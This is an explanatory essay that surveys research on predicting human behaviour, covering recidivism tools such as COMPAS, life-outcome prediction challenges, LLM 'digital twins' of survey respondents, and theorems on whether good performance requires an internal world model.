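Suppose ten prisoners have identical records and three of them will reoffend. A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting reoffending as 1 and not reoffending as 0. Lower scores are better. A formula fitted to many such records gives each man a 30% chance of reoffending and scores 0.21, the best possible score when every man gets the same forecast. A psychiatrist who has met the men gives three of them an 80% chance and the other seven 10%. She beats the formula if all three of her picks are right, scoring 0.02, or if two are, scoring 0.16. If only one is right, which is about what she would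 get by guessing, she scores 0.30 and does worse than the formula.

Recht proves that, for any group of people with the same data, the best forecast for each person under the Brier score is the share of the group that has the outcome. A formula can estimate that share by counting past cases, without anything resembling insight into the people. The clinician can beat the formula only by knowing something that isn't in the data and being right about it often enough.

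Meehl accepted that clinicians sometimes know things that a statistical table leaves out. In his best-known example, a table of past behaviour gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who understands what going to the cinema involves will lower the forecast to near zero, even if nobody in the table ever broke a leg. Meehl proposed counting how often clinicians are right when they make an exception, and ignoring their exceptions if their record is worse than the table's.

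This is reasonable advice for a parole board but a poor test of understanding, since an average gives little weight to the unusual cases that Andrews singled out. A clinician could be the only one to foresee every broken leg and still predict less accurately than a formula because of inconsistent judgments about ordinary Fridays. Meehl himself thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions, which have no short list of answers to score.

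Recht's "almost" also matters because the argument assumes that the future resembles the past and that there are enough past cases to estimate q, and neither is guaranteed. Statistical rules become less accurate as populations change, and Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they lose their value within years. The comparisons Meehl collected were therefore worth making, because they show that in many clinics and prisons the assumptions held well enough for counting past cases to predict better than expert judgment.

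### Two facts about a defendant

American courts now use commercial descendants of Burgess's sum. The best known is COMPAS, the tool at issue in the Loomis case. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants, giving sex, age, current charge and past offences. The participants guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions reached 67%, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). Farid said it was "kind of obvious" that young people with many convictions are high-risk.

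About 48% of the defendants in these data were arrested again, so always predicting "no" would have been right 52% of the time. COMPAS improved on that by 13 percentage points, and so did a formula that used only two facts about each defendant.

Dressel and Farid described COMPAS as having 137 features. The company behind it, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these describe a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. If so, the difference in inputs was smaller than two against 137, but the objection doesn't affect the accuracy figures.

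The finding about lay people has held up less well than the finding about the formula. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with nearly the same result. Participants were right 64% of the time, COMPAS 65% and a simple logistic regression 68%. The researchers then changed the conditions. Dressel and Farid had told participants after every guess whether it was right, which judges rarely find out, and had used a group in which about half reoffended. When Lin and colleagues asked about violent crime, for which only 11% were arrested again, COMPAS and the regression were both right 89% of the time. Participants were right 83% of the time with feedback but only 60% without it, because they kept overestimating the risk even though the researchers had told them the true rate.

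But a rule that predicts that nobody will be arrested for violence is also right 89% of the time. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested how well people and formulas ranked defendants by risk. In one dataset with fuller case descriptions, the half of the defendants whom participants thought riskiest contained 58% of the people who later went back to prison, little better than chance. The half that an existing checklist ranked riskiest contained 74%, and the half that the researchers' own regression ranked riskiest contained 80%. So formulas do predict better than untrained people in conditions closer to a courtroom, which is consistent with Meehl's result. The best performer, the regression, was still a weighted sum.

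More elaborate methods have not improved predictions much. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) summarises later work in which models short enough to fit on one page matched the accuracy of opaque ones on data from Florida and Kentucky, and beat COMPAS. The systematic review *Machine learning for violence prediction* (2025) cites a study in which random forests, which combine many decision trees, did no better than logistic regression at predicting sexual reoffending. *Man and machine* (2026) notes that people generally assume machine learning is superior, yet agencies seldom use its advanced forms to assess the risk of crime.

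### Likes and friends

Predicting personality seems closer to understanding someone than predicting an arrest does. In 2015 Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell reported that a computer could judge people's personalities from their Facebook Likes more accurately than their friends could. The computer's judgements correlated at 0.56 with the users' own answers to a personality questionnaire, compared with 0.49 for the friends' judgements.

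The predictions came from a LASSO regression, according to *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, which reused them. A LASSO is a weighted sum fitted under a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero. It contains nothing about why a sociable person might like one page and not another. An earlier study by Kosinski and colleagues was similarly mechanical. The researchers reduced a table of 55,000 Likes to 100 summary numbers per user and predicted traits from those, according to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*. For the five main personality traits, the correlations were between 0.29 and 0.43. *Toward Psychoinformatics* points out that a correlation of 0.40 means that predictions and test results share only 16% of their variance. Squaring the 2015 correlations in the same way gives 31% for the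 computer and 24% for the friends.

The comparison also favoured the formula. The task was to predict a person's answers to a questionnaire, and the researchers had fitted the formula to thousands of other users' answers to the same questionnaire, while the friends had no such training. A friend who knows that someone has avoided parties since a divorce may understand that person very well, but in this comparison that knowledge could only make the friend's guess about extraversion slightly better.

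### How predictable lives are

Arrests and questionnaire answers are narrow targets. To find out how well anyone can predict the course of a life, researchers need a measure that works for grades, income and illness alike. The usual choice is R², which compares a system's errors with the errors one would make by giving everybody the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of the system's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average)

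Suppose the average height of fifteen-year-olds in earlier data was 167 cm, with girls at 162 cm and boys at 172 cm. One rule predicts the heights of four new teenagers from sex alone.

| | Height (cm) | Squared error, predicting 167 for all | Squared error, predicting by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 155 | 144 | 49 |
| Greta | 169 | 4 | 49 |
| Tom | 165 | 4 | 49 |
| Karim | 179 | 144 | 49 |
| **Total** | | **296** | **196** |

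R² is 1 − 196/296, or 0.34. Perfect predictions would give 1, and predictions worse than guessing the average for everyone would give a negative value. Because R² uses squared errors, it makes small improvements look bigger. At an R² of 0.19, the typical error is only 10% smaller than it would be from guessing the average.

In the Fragile Families Challenge, hundreds of researchers competed to predict six outcomes for American children at age 15, using 12,942 pieces of information about each family collected between the child's birth and age nine. The best score for predicting school grades was 0.19. For all six outcomes, the best entries only modestly outperformed a linear regression with four variables that an expert had chosen.

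Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, extended the prediction task from six outcomes to 484, using the same long-running study. The outcomes range from a teenager's health to household income and whether the home looked dark inside. For each outcome, the researchers trained up to 15,160 models, chose the best on one part of the data and tested it on another. The median R² was 0.03, which means the typical error was about 1.5% smaller than it would be from predicting the average for everyone. For 31% of the outcomes, the best model did no better than predicting the average.

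They also measured skill, an idea they took from weather forecasting. Meteorologists don't give a model much credit for a forecast that one could have made by assuming that tomorrow will be like today. They subtract the performance of a deliberately simple prediction, the baseline. The baseline here was a regression on a single feature, which the computer picked automatically:

skill = R² of the winning model − R² of the baseline

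The median skill was 0.01. Low skill is unsurprising for outcomes that nothing predicts well, but skill was also low among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35 and the median skill was 0.06. For most outcomes that the elaborate procedure could predict, one feature could predict them nearly as well.

Height at 15 looked like an exception because the baseline was weak. The baseline used only the single best feature, the child's sex, and had an R² of 0.33. The winning model reached 0.62, a skill of 0.29. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height at nine, relative to other children of that age, the baseline's R² also reached 0.62. Tall children tend to become tall teenagers, and accounting for this removes nearly all of the model's apparent skill. That skill is therefore little evidence that the model had discovered something intricate about how children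 grow.

Cantrell and colleagues picked the second feature by hand, using what they knew about growth, just as Burgess used what he knew about prisoners to choose his 21 facts. The choice of inputs for a simple formula often reflects a little human understanding. This helps explain why such formulas predict well, but it is no reason to think the formulas themselves understand anything.

Facts about the parents were more predictable than facts about the teenagers, with median R² values of 0.11 and 0.02. Scales that average several questions were more predictable than other outcomes, since random errors in individual answers partly cancel out. But these patterns were weak, and no area of social life was reliably predictable.

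### More data and a ceiling

The Fragile Families Challenge had data on a few thousand families, which is a small sample. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that its poor results show that lives are unpredictable only if one can rule out other explanations, such as too few families or missing features.

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues had already claimed in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) that better data would change the result, writing that "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible". They used Danish registers that record the jobs, incomes, addresses and diagnoses of about six million people day by day. They turned each life into a sequence of events and trained a network called life2vec on these sequences, much as engineers train a language model on text. The network then predicted which people aged 30 to 55 would die within four years. On a measure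 of agreement between predictions and outcomes, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.41, 11% better than the other methods the researchers tried. It also predicted people's answers to four questions about extraversion better than chance, but on two of them its lead over an older type of network was not statistically significant.

So life2vec outperformed even baselines stronger than a single feature, though it is debatable whether a score of 0.41 counts as "accurate". Death is also relatively easy to predict for a system that sees hospital diagnoses, so this result is little evidence that grades or careers can be predicted as well.

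A large Dutch competition has since come closer to a fair test of whether more data would help. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some trained their models on national register data for about four million people, while others used survey data with known outcomes for 987 people.

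The organisers graded entries by the F1 score, which combines recall (of the people who had a child, the share the model predicted would) and precision (of the people it predicted would have a child, the share who did). F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum. The best register model had a recall of 64% and a precision of 55%, so F1 = 2 × 0.64 × 0.55 / (0.64 + 0.55) = 0.59. The best survey model had a recall of 66% and a precision of 91%, for an F1 of 0.76.

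Both winners were ensembles of decision trees, a well-established method. A version of life2vec adapted to the task scored 0.57 on the registers, as did a large language model trained on life histories written out as text. The winners did much better than a regression on a few demographic facts such as age and partnership, which scored 0.19 on the registers and 0.25 on the survey. But a simple rule based on one survey question, whether and when people intended to have a child, scored 0.64, close to the best survey model. Only 38% of the survey entries beat it.

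This probably also explains much of the survey's advantage. The gap between the F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.59 is partly an artefact, because F1 depends on how common the outcome is and births were more common in the survey sample. After the organisers corrected for that, the survey model still scored 0.63. Data from a thousand people who had said what they wanted therefore predicted births at least as well as four million people's records, and those predictions relied largely on the respondents' own understanding.

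Sivak and colleagues then asked how good a prediction could be. They simulated a population where only age, partnership and intentions matter, and where everyone acts on an intention that never changes. Chance still determines the month in which a couple conceives, whether the pregnancy continues and whether contraception fails. A model given all three factors reached an F1 of 0.94 for the survey if 1% of births came from failed contraception, and 0.86 if 17% did. The figures for the registers were 0.96 and 0.88.

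The actual results fall well below this ceiling, so chance in reproduction doesn't explain most of the shortfall. Missing information may explain some of it, and so may chance in other parts of life. The simulation leaves out events such as losing a job, splitting up or changing one's mind, so the true ceiling is probably lower than the estimate. Adding more people with the same kind of data would hardly help, because the register model improved very little beyond 100,000 training cases. Health records might help, since the competitors had none from the registers.

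### Equally accurate models, different stories

Even accurate predictions may not reveal why people do what they do. Imagine 100 pupils, of whom 40 live far from school and often miss lessons, and 40 live nearby and rarely miss any. Another ten live far away but rarely miss lessons, and the last ten live nearby but often do. At the end of the year, 32 pupils in the first group fail, 4 in the second, and 5 in each group of ten. A model that predicts failure only for pupils who often miss lessons is right about 78 of the 100, and so is a model that predicts failure only for those who live far away.

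A reader might conclude from the first model that absence is the problem, and from the second that the journey is. The models' accuracy gives no reason to prefer either explanation, and both could be wrong if, say, poverty is the cause of it all. The two models also give different predictions for 20 of the pupils. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines the same problem in models of reoffending, where a prediction about a person can depend on which of several equally good models an agency happened to choose.

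Statisticians call it the Rashomon effect when equally accurate models rely on different features, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Del Giudice gives the example of a team that trained five types of model to tell men from women by the volumes of their brain regions. All five were right 86 to 90% of the time and mostly classified individuals the same way, yet they relied on markedly different regions. The team concluded that universal male and female brain types do not seem to exist. Del Giudice replies that this doesn't follow, because when many features are correlated, different models can be expected to rely on different ones whether or not there is a stable difference underneath. Another team made the opposite mistake. It built a model that was 97% accurate and took the regions the model used to be the main places where men's and women's brains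 differ, although the method was designed to use only a few regions.

Del Giudice uses the term "prediction-explanation fallacy" for treating a model built to predict as an explanation, without allowing for what its builders gave up to make it predict well. A conclusion reached this way may still be true, but the model's accuracy doesn't establish it.

Some psychologists would put more trust in prediction. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, complain that their field has produced intricate theories of the mind with little ability to predict what anyone will do. They think more attention to prediction would ultimately lead to greater understanding. An account of extraversion that predicts nothing about extraverts does deserve suspicion. But prediction can rule out some explanations without showing which of the others is right. Yarkoni and Westfall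 also allow that psychologists may have to choose between complex models that predict well and models that people can understand.

### Understanding what one could not predict

Understanding people doesn't mean predicting them well, either. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 40 families from the Fragile Families data, many chosen because the best algorithm had badly mispredicted the child's grades. The main interviewer for each family knew neither the grades nor the algorithm's prediction.

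Bella had a happy childhood with two employed parents, but by 15 she was fighting at school and struggling in class. After the last survey used by the algorithm, her father had died unexpectedly and her mother had become depressed. Charles averaged 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, though the algorithm had predicted 3.15. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. Lola did better than predicted, at 3.75 against 3.04. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning while her mother was in trouble, and no survey question covered neighbours like that. Hennessey had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest answer available, but it didn't show that the two fought physically and that her mother sometimes called the police.

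Lundberg and colleagues use these cases to split prediction error into two parts. The first, irreducible error, arises because children with identical recorded data still get different grades. No algorithm can reduce it without new information. The second, learning error, is the gap between the algorithm's prediction and the true average grade for such children.

average squared error = variation among children with identical data + squared error in estimating their average

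Collecting data on more children reduces only the second part. Recording more facts about each child can reduce the first, but it makes the second harder to keep small. 12,942 yes-or-no facts would have 2¹²⁹⁴² possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Even a model restricted to 1,000 facts and their pairings has 500,500 weights to estimate from about 2,000 children.

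The interviewers may have understood these teenagers, or they may only have told plausible stories afterwards. Many children lose a father and keep up their grades, and a determined interviewer can find some misfortune in most lives. The stories are more convincing when they imply something we can check. Charles's mother banned him from the basement, and by his account he got As in every later year. This is a single case, and other things may have changed too, but it is the kind of evidence we should expect from a good explanation. Someone who thinks understanding is only prediction could accept it, since knowing about the basement improves the forecast, though no one could have known about it when Charles was nine.

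Understanding a process well sometimes explains why its outcomes are hard to predict. If two couples are the same age, equally fertile and equally keen to have a child, one may conceive in the first month and the other in the third year. Researchers know roughly how likely conception is in a given month and how often pregnancies fail. Sivak and colleagues used that knowledge to estimate how often even the best forecast would be wrong.

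## How much of a prediction is about the individual

Suppose Ana and Ben each rate, from 0 to 100, how much they enjoy eating out and how much they enjoy filling in forms. Ana answers 85 and 10, and Ben answers 75 and 30. The average answers are 80 and 20, since most people like restaurants and dislike forms. A system that predicts 80 and 20 for everyone is off by 5 and 10 points for each of them. Its average error is 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, or an accuracy of 92.5%, but its predictions don't distinguish Ana from Ben because they are the same for both.

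A correlation can also make a system look better at distinguishing between people than it is. Ana's answers drop from the first question to the second and so do the predictions, so the correlation across her two questions is a perfect 1. To test whether a system distinguishes between people, one has to check whether the people with higher predictions on a single question also gave higher answers to it. Predicting 80 for everyone fails this test. A system that predicted 92.5 for Ana and 82.5 for Ben on eating out, and 17.5 and 37.5 on forms, would pass because it puts them in the right order both times. But it would be off by 7.5 points every time, so its accuracy would be no higher.

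### The parts of an answer

The average answer to a question is its item mean, and a person's deviation is their answer minus the item mean. Ana's deviations are +5 and −10. Some of that may be accidental, because she may have just had a good lunch or misread the scale. Researchers separate the lasting part from the accidental part by asking the same people the same questions twice. Suppose a month later Ana answers 83 and 14 and Ben answers 77 and 26, which leaves the item means unchanged. Ana's deviations are now +3 and −6. Her average deviations over the two occasions, +4 and −8, give a rough estimate of the lasting part, and the rest is noise.

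The stable part has two components. One is a person's general tendency to answer high or low, whatever the question. Ana's stable deviations average −2, so she rates things slightly lower than most people do. The other component is what remains of her stable deviation on a particular question after subtracting that tendency, which is +6 for eating out and −6 for forms. Her first answer about eating out is therefore 80 − 2 + 6 + 1 = 85.

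| | First answer | Item mean | General tendency | Response to this question | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, eating out | 85 | 80 | −2 | +6 | +1 |
| Ana, forms | 10 | 20 | −2 | −6 | −2 |
| Ben, eating out | 75 | 80 | +2 | −6 | −1 |
| Ben, forms | 30 | 20 | +2 | +6 | +2 |

Much of what people learn as they get to know Ana is question-specific. They find out that she loves restaurants and can't stand forms, rather than that her ratings run two points low.

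### Digital twins

Companies and social scientists have begun to use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. To make a "digital twin", they give the model a description of one real person, called a persona, and tell it to answer as that person would. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, published a large dataset for building such twins. They asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions about background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, and later repeated 88 of the questions. In a first test, the twins were about 72% accurate on questions left out of their personas. This was 88% of the accuracy people achieved when reproducing their own earlier answers.

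In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) set a harder test by inviting the same people back for 19 new studies. These had 164 outcomes, registered in advance, such as willingness to share a news article or attitudes to hiring algorithms. To measure accuracy, they divided the average error by the length of the answer scale and subtracted the result from 1. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation across people. They then ran the same model with less information about each person.

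| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 75% is only slightly better than the 73% reached by a model with no information about the person, and random answers reach 63%. Hundreds of personal answers barely improved on the accuracy achieved with 14 demographic facts. They did raise the correlation, so the full twins were somewhat better at telling people apart, but a correlation of 0.197 is still low. Some of it may not reflect differences between people. Participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, which allowed the model with no personal information to reach 0.080, and the full twins could benefit from this too.

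Peng and colleagues then described five distortions in the errors. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of the model with no persona than to those of the people they were supposed to copy. They call this insufficient individuation. They also found stereotyping, since the full twins' answers were even closer to those of twins built from demographic facts alone. These distances are weaker evidence than they seem, because people's answers contain noise and two sets of answers from one model share that model's biases. Even a good twin might therefore resemble another twin more than its human original.

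Suchecki and Florès (2026) provide better evidence of stereotyping in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They gave two language models the profiles of 14,000 real respondents from 28 European countries. The profiles accounted for 19% of the variation in people's own answers to 15 attitude questions, and produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers. The gap would remain even if half the variation in people's answers were noise. People with the same profile disagree a good deal, and the models largely leave that disagreement out.

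The twins were also distorted in three other ways. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They leaned towards certain opinions, for example expressing more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring algorithms than their human counterparts did. And they were too rational, correctly answering factual questions that people got wrong and avoiding common errors of judgement. One exception was the default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option. Twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because they had learned the expected result from the published literature.

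### What the twins miss

A correlation of 0.2 could mean that the twins are poor predictors, or that people's answers are too noisy for anything to predict. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, using the two datasets just described and two others.

In all four datasets, a baseline that predicts the average answer to each question (the item mean) for everyone was more accurate than each language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. On Toubia and colleagues' questions, the twins were 89% as accurate as people repeating their own answers, and the item means were 93% as accurate. So a model can score around 90% on this measure without any information about the individual. Few studies would have detected this. Of the 52 papers applying such simulations that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, only six compared predictions with each participant's answers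 across several questions, and none of the six reported the item-mean baseline.

The baseline has an advantage because it uses other participants' answers to the same question, while the model has to estimate how people in general answer. A model could therefore do worse than the baseline and still have picked up something about Ana. To check, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the item mean from every answer and every prediction, then squared the correlation between the two sets of deviations. The result would be 100% if the predicted deviations rose and fell exactly in step with the real ones, but it was between 1.8% and 10.8%. In Peng and colleagues' data it was 4.4%, and it fell almost to zero when Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the predictions to other participants. The twins therefore contain some information about the right person, but very little.

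Based on the repeated questions, 61.2% of the variation in deviations was stable and 38.8% was noise. Question-specific responses made up 54.8 of those 61.2 percentage points, and general tendencies only 6.4. The language model recovered about a third of the general tendencies but only about a tenth of the question-specific part. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of the question-specific part, so noise can't explain most of the model's failure.

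A machine that stored Ana's old questionnaire and read it back would therefore do almost six times as well as the language model on this measure, with no more understanding than Block's table of conversations. So recovering the question-specific part is not enough for understanding either. The figures also come from just 49 questions, many of them from experiments on errors of judgement, and the shares could differ for questions about religion or family.

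The obvious remedies helped little. In Peng and colleagues' data, the squared correlation rose from 0.1% with no persona to 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the full record. Switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve on 4.4%. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on human answers, raised the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But this added variety did not help the model predict which person would give which answer, and the question-specific part it recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points.

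Results from a third dataset suggest why fine-tuning can look more successful than it is. One fine-tuned model scored 7.6% on the studies used in its training but only 0.7% on studies left out of its training, where an untuned model scored 1.8%.

The models in these tests are no longer the strongest available. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated Toubia and colleagues' test with several other models, including the newer DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Accuracy ranged from 68% to 72%, but most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks the correlations were no better than chance.

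### Two hours of conversation

The most encouraging results come from simulations based on interviews. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues used a language model to simulate more than 1,000 Americans, drawing on a two-hour interview with each. The simulations predicted people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. That ratio became the best-known evidence that a language model can substitute for a particular person.

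On its own, the ratio has the weakness that Ahn and colleagues identified. Park, Zou and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added the missing comparison. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) now reports how often each method picks exactly the answer the participant gave.

| Method | Exact matches | Share of people's own consistency |
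|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer achieves 75% of people's own consistency, so most of an 85% score can come without any knowledge of the individual. But the interviews add a good deal. The most common answer falls about 20 percentage points short of people's own consistency. Demographic facts make up one of those points, the interview makes up ten, and the interview and survey answers together make up more than 13.

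Park and colleagues also repeated one of Peng and colleagues' checks. A simulation built from demographic facts agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. A simulation built from interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time. This makes it hard to argue that language models can only predict the average person.

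Several things may explain why these results are so much better than Ahn and colleagues'. The two teams measured success differently, and Park and colleagues used a newer model. The General Social Survey also covers politics, religion, work and family, which people talk about when asked to tell the story of their lives. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, but in the interviews participants still stated their answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave grounds for inferring their answers to about four in ten. Inferring an answer is more impressive than finding it in the transcript, which is closer to reading back Ana's old questionnaire. In one example, a participant mentions being a student, and the model infers that this person probably has no supervisor at work.

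The advantage disappeared when participants played games in which they could share real money, keep it or trust someone else with it. Simulations with interviews and survey answers had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for simulations with only demographic facts and 0.28 for predicting the average choice. Participants' own choices were fairly consistent, differing by an average of 0.21 two weeks later, so more accurate predictions were possible. People's accounts of themselves helped the model predict what they would say about themselves, but not how they would treat a stranger when it cost them money. Three of the researchers later founded a company that develops such simulations, but they had already designed the study and collected the data, and they report the failure on the games.

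A newer approach replaces the long description with an estimate of what a person values. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to turn a person's survey answers into 32 numbers that summarise their values. A second network turns those numbers into a small change to a language model's internal activity, which shifts its answers towards that person's. The system also chooses the next question by estimating how much each one would help later predictions, and it stops when no remaining question would help much. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and kept 94% of the improvement from a full set of answers.

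Xu and colleagues compared predictions from a person's own profile with predictions from somebody else's, a control that many earlier studies lacked. On the World Values Survey, the part of the system that infers values was right 8.7 percentage points more often with the person's own profile. On a second survey, about medicine, science and beliefs about the world, the difference was small. So part of a person's stable responses can come from a few broad values, at least when the questions are about values.

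### Missing information or poor use

Twins could miss Ana's dislike of forms because her record contains nothing relevant to it, or because the model fails to use the relevant information. Better records would solve the first problem, and better models or training would solve the second.

Some evidence points to missing information. Ahn and colleagues found that the twins recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variation in deviations on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4 on 29 questions unrelated to that task. The question-specific part was similar in size for both sets, at 56% and 50%. The personas included each person's party and political ideology, which are directly relevant to policies but hardly relevant to puzzles about probability. Zhang and Ma similarly found that a selection of closely related facts predicted personality nearly as well as the full record. But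 Ahn and colleagues point out that the policy result doesn't settle the matter, since models might also be better at using political information than other kinds.

The evidence that models use information poorly is firmer. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a weighted sum with a penalty that keeps the weights small, to the same records used to build the twins. It scored 15.4% on Toubia and colleagues' questions, against 5.3% for the language model, and 9.0% on Peng and colleagues', against 4.4%. So the records must contain relevant information that the language model did not turn into correct predictions. Suchecki and Florès found a similar gap. Typical answers for each profile, estimated from the human data, correlated at 0.44 with individuals' actual answers, whereas the language models' answers correlated at 0.28 and 0.26.

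The comparison somewhat favors the regression, which researchers fitted to other people's answers to the same question it had to predict. It could therefore learn, for example, that anxious people dislike forms, while the language models had to infer such connections from general knowledge. They may have predicted less accurately because they lacked information about how personal facts relate to an unfamiliar question, rather than because they didn't use those facts. Park and colleagues' results suggest that training on other people's data helps. Fine-tuning a smaller model on other participants' interviews and answers raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than the much stronger Claude model reached without such training.

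Xu and colleagues' results also suggest that the form of the information can matter. Their system was 2.6 percentage points more accurate on the World Values Survey than a language model that had the same answers in its prompt. The two were about equally accurate on questions where people were most divided.

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) asked several older models to fill in a personality questionnaire as the author of a set of Facebook posts. Neither the posts nor longer samples of them reliably improved on the models' default answers, and predictions were generally worst for people with unusually high or low scores. When the researchers supplied the person's actual trait scores instead, GPT-4 could turn them into consistent answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. So either the posts don't reveal the trait or the model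 can't find it there, and these two explanations are especially hard to separate in this case.

Both explanations are probably right to some extent. On Toubia and colleagues' questions, the language model captured about 9% of the stable variation and the regression about 25%, so at least 16 percentage points of the shortfall come from how the model uses its information. The remaining 75% may depend on facts that no one recorded or on combinations of recorded facts that a weighted sum cannot capture, and nobody knows how much is due to each. Park and colleagues' data could help separate the two, since their participants gave long interviews and answered the same questions twice. Splitting those answers in Ahn and colleagues' way would show how much of a person's stable response to a particular question one can predict from a rich account of their life, and how much one can learn only by asking.

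## When good performance requires an internal model

Block's table of conversations shows that good answers do not strictly require a model, but his critics reply that no system of realistic size could give such answers without one. Several mathematical results bear on when the critics are right. Each concerns whether, if a system performs well over some range of tasks, one can recover a model of its surroundings from its behaviour.

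Researchers do not agree on what such a model is. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) says the term "world model" is loosely defined and covers anything from learned simulators to systems that generate observations and actions together. In most of the results below, a model is a set of probabilities for how likely each next situation is, given the current situation and the action taken. This definition requires less than the sense of "internal model" used so far, because it doesn't specify how the system stores the probabilities or whether it works anything out from them.

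### Every good regulator

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper whose title states its conclusion, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." A regulator is anything that keeps a quantity steady, as a thermostat does. If this were true, a bank that kept its losses steady would have to be a model of its borrowers.

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a regulator sees the state of a system and responds, and the state and response together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcomes as uniform as possible. They measured this by entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more varied. For example, a heating controller might respond to cold weather sometimes with the high setting, which brings the room to its usual 20 degrees, and sometimes with the low one, which leaves it at 16. Always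 choosing the high setting would make the outcomes more uniform. Varying the response to a given state therefore never helps, and the theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way.

Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model because each state of the system corresponds to one response. But every state could correspond to the same response. A bank that lent only against a full cash deposit would have perfectly steady losses, and by this definition its single rule would be a model of its borrowers. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) raises this problem. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) adds that the theorem doesn't cover every good regulator, since one that alternates needlessly between two equally good responses to the same state regulates just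 as well. The slogan is still popular, and *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the theorem as a guide to building world models for AI.

### Doing well under many interventions

Richens and Everitt require much more than steady performance. Their agent makes a single decision, and its payoff depends on that decision and on the state of the world, which the decision doesn't affect. A researcher then intervenes by setting the value of some variable rather than observing it, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent must still choose well without retraining.

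A small example shows how much such choices reveal. Each morning, an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella. If it does, it gains 4 points when it rains and loses 1 when it doesn't. A researcher tells the agent that a machine will set the wind to the west with probability m and will otherwise force the day to be dry. If a west wind brings rain with probability q, the chance of rain is mq, and carrying the umbrella earns an average of 4mq − (1 − mq) = 5mq − 1 points. The agent should therefore carry it once mq exceeds 0.2. If the researcher raises m slowly and the agent switches at 0.4, q must be 0.5. If the researcher repeats the test with a north wind and the agent switches at 0.8, q is 0.25 for that wind. The agent's choices thus reveal that the wind affects the chance of rain, and by how much.

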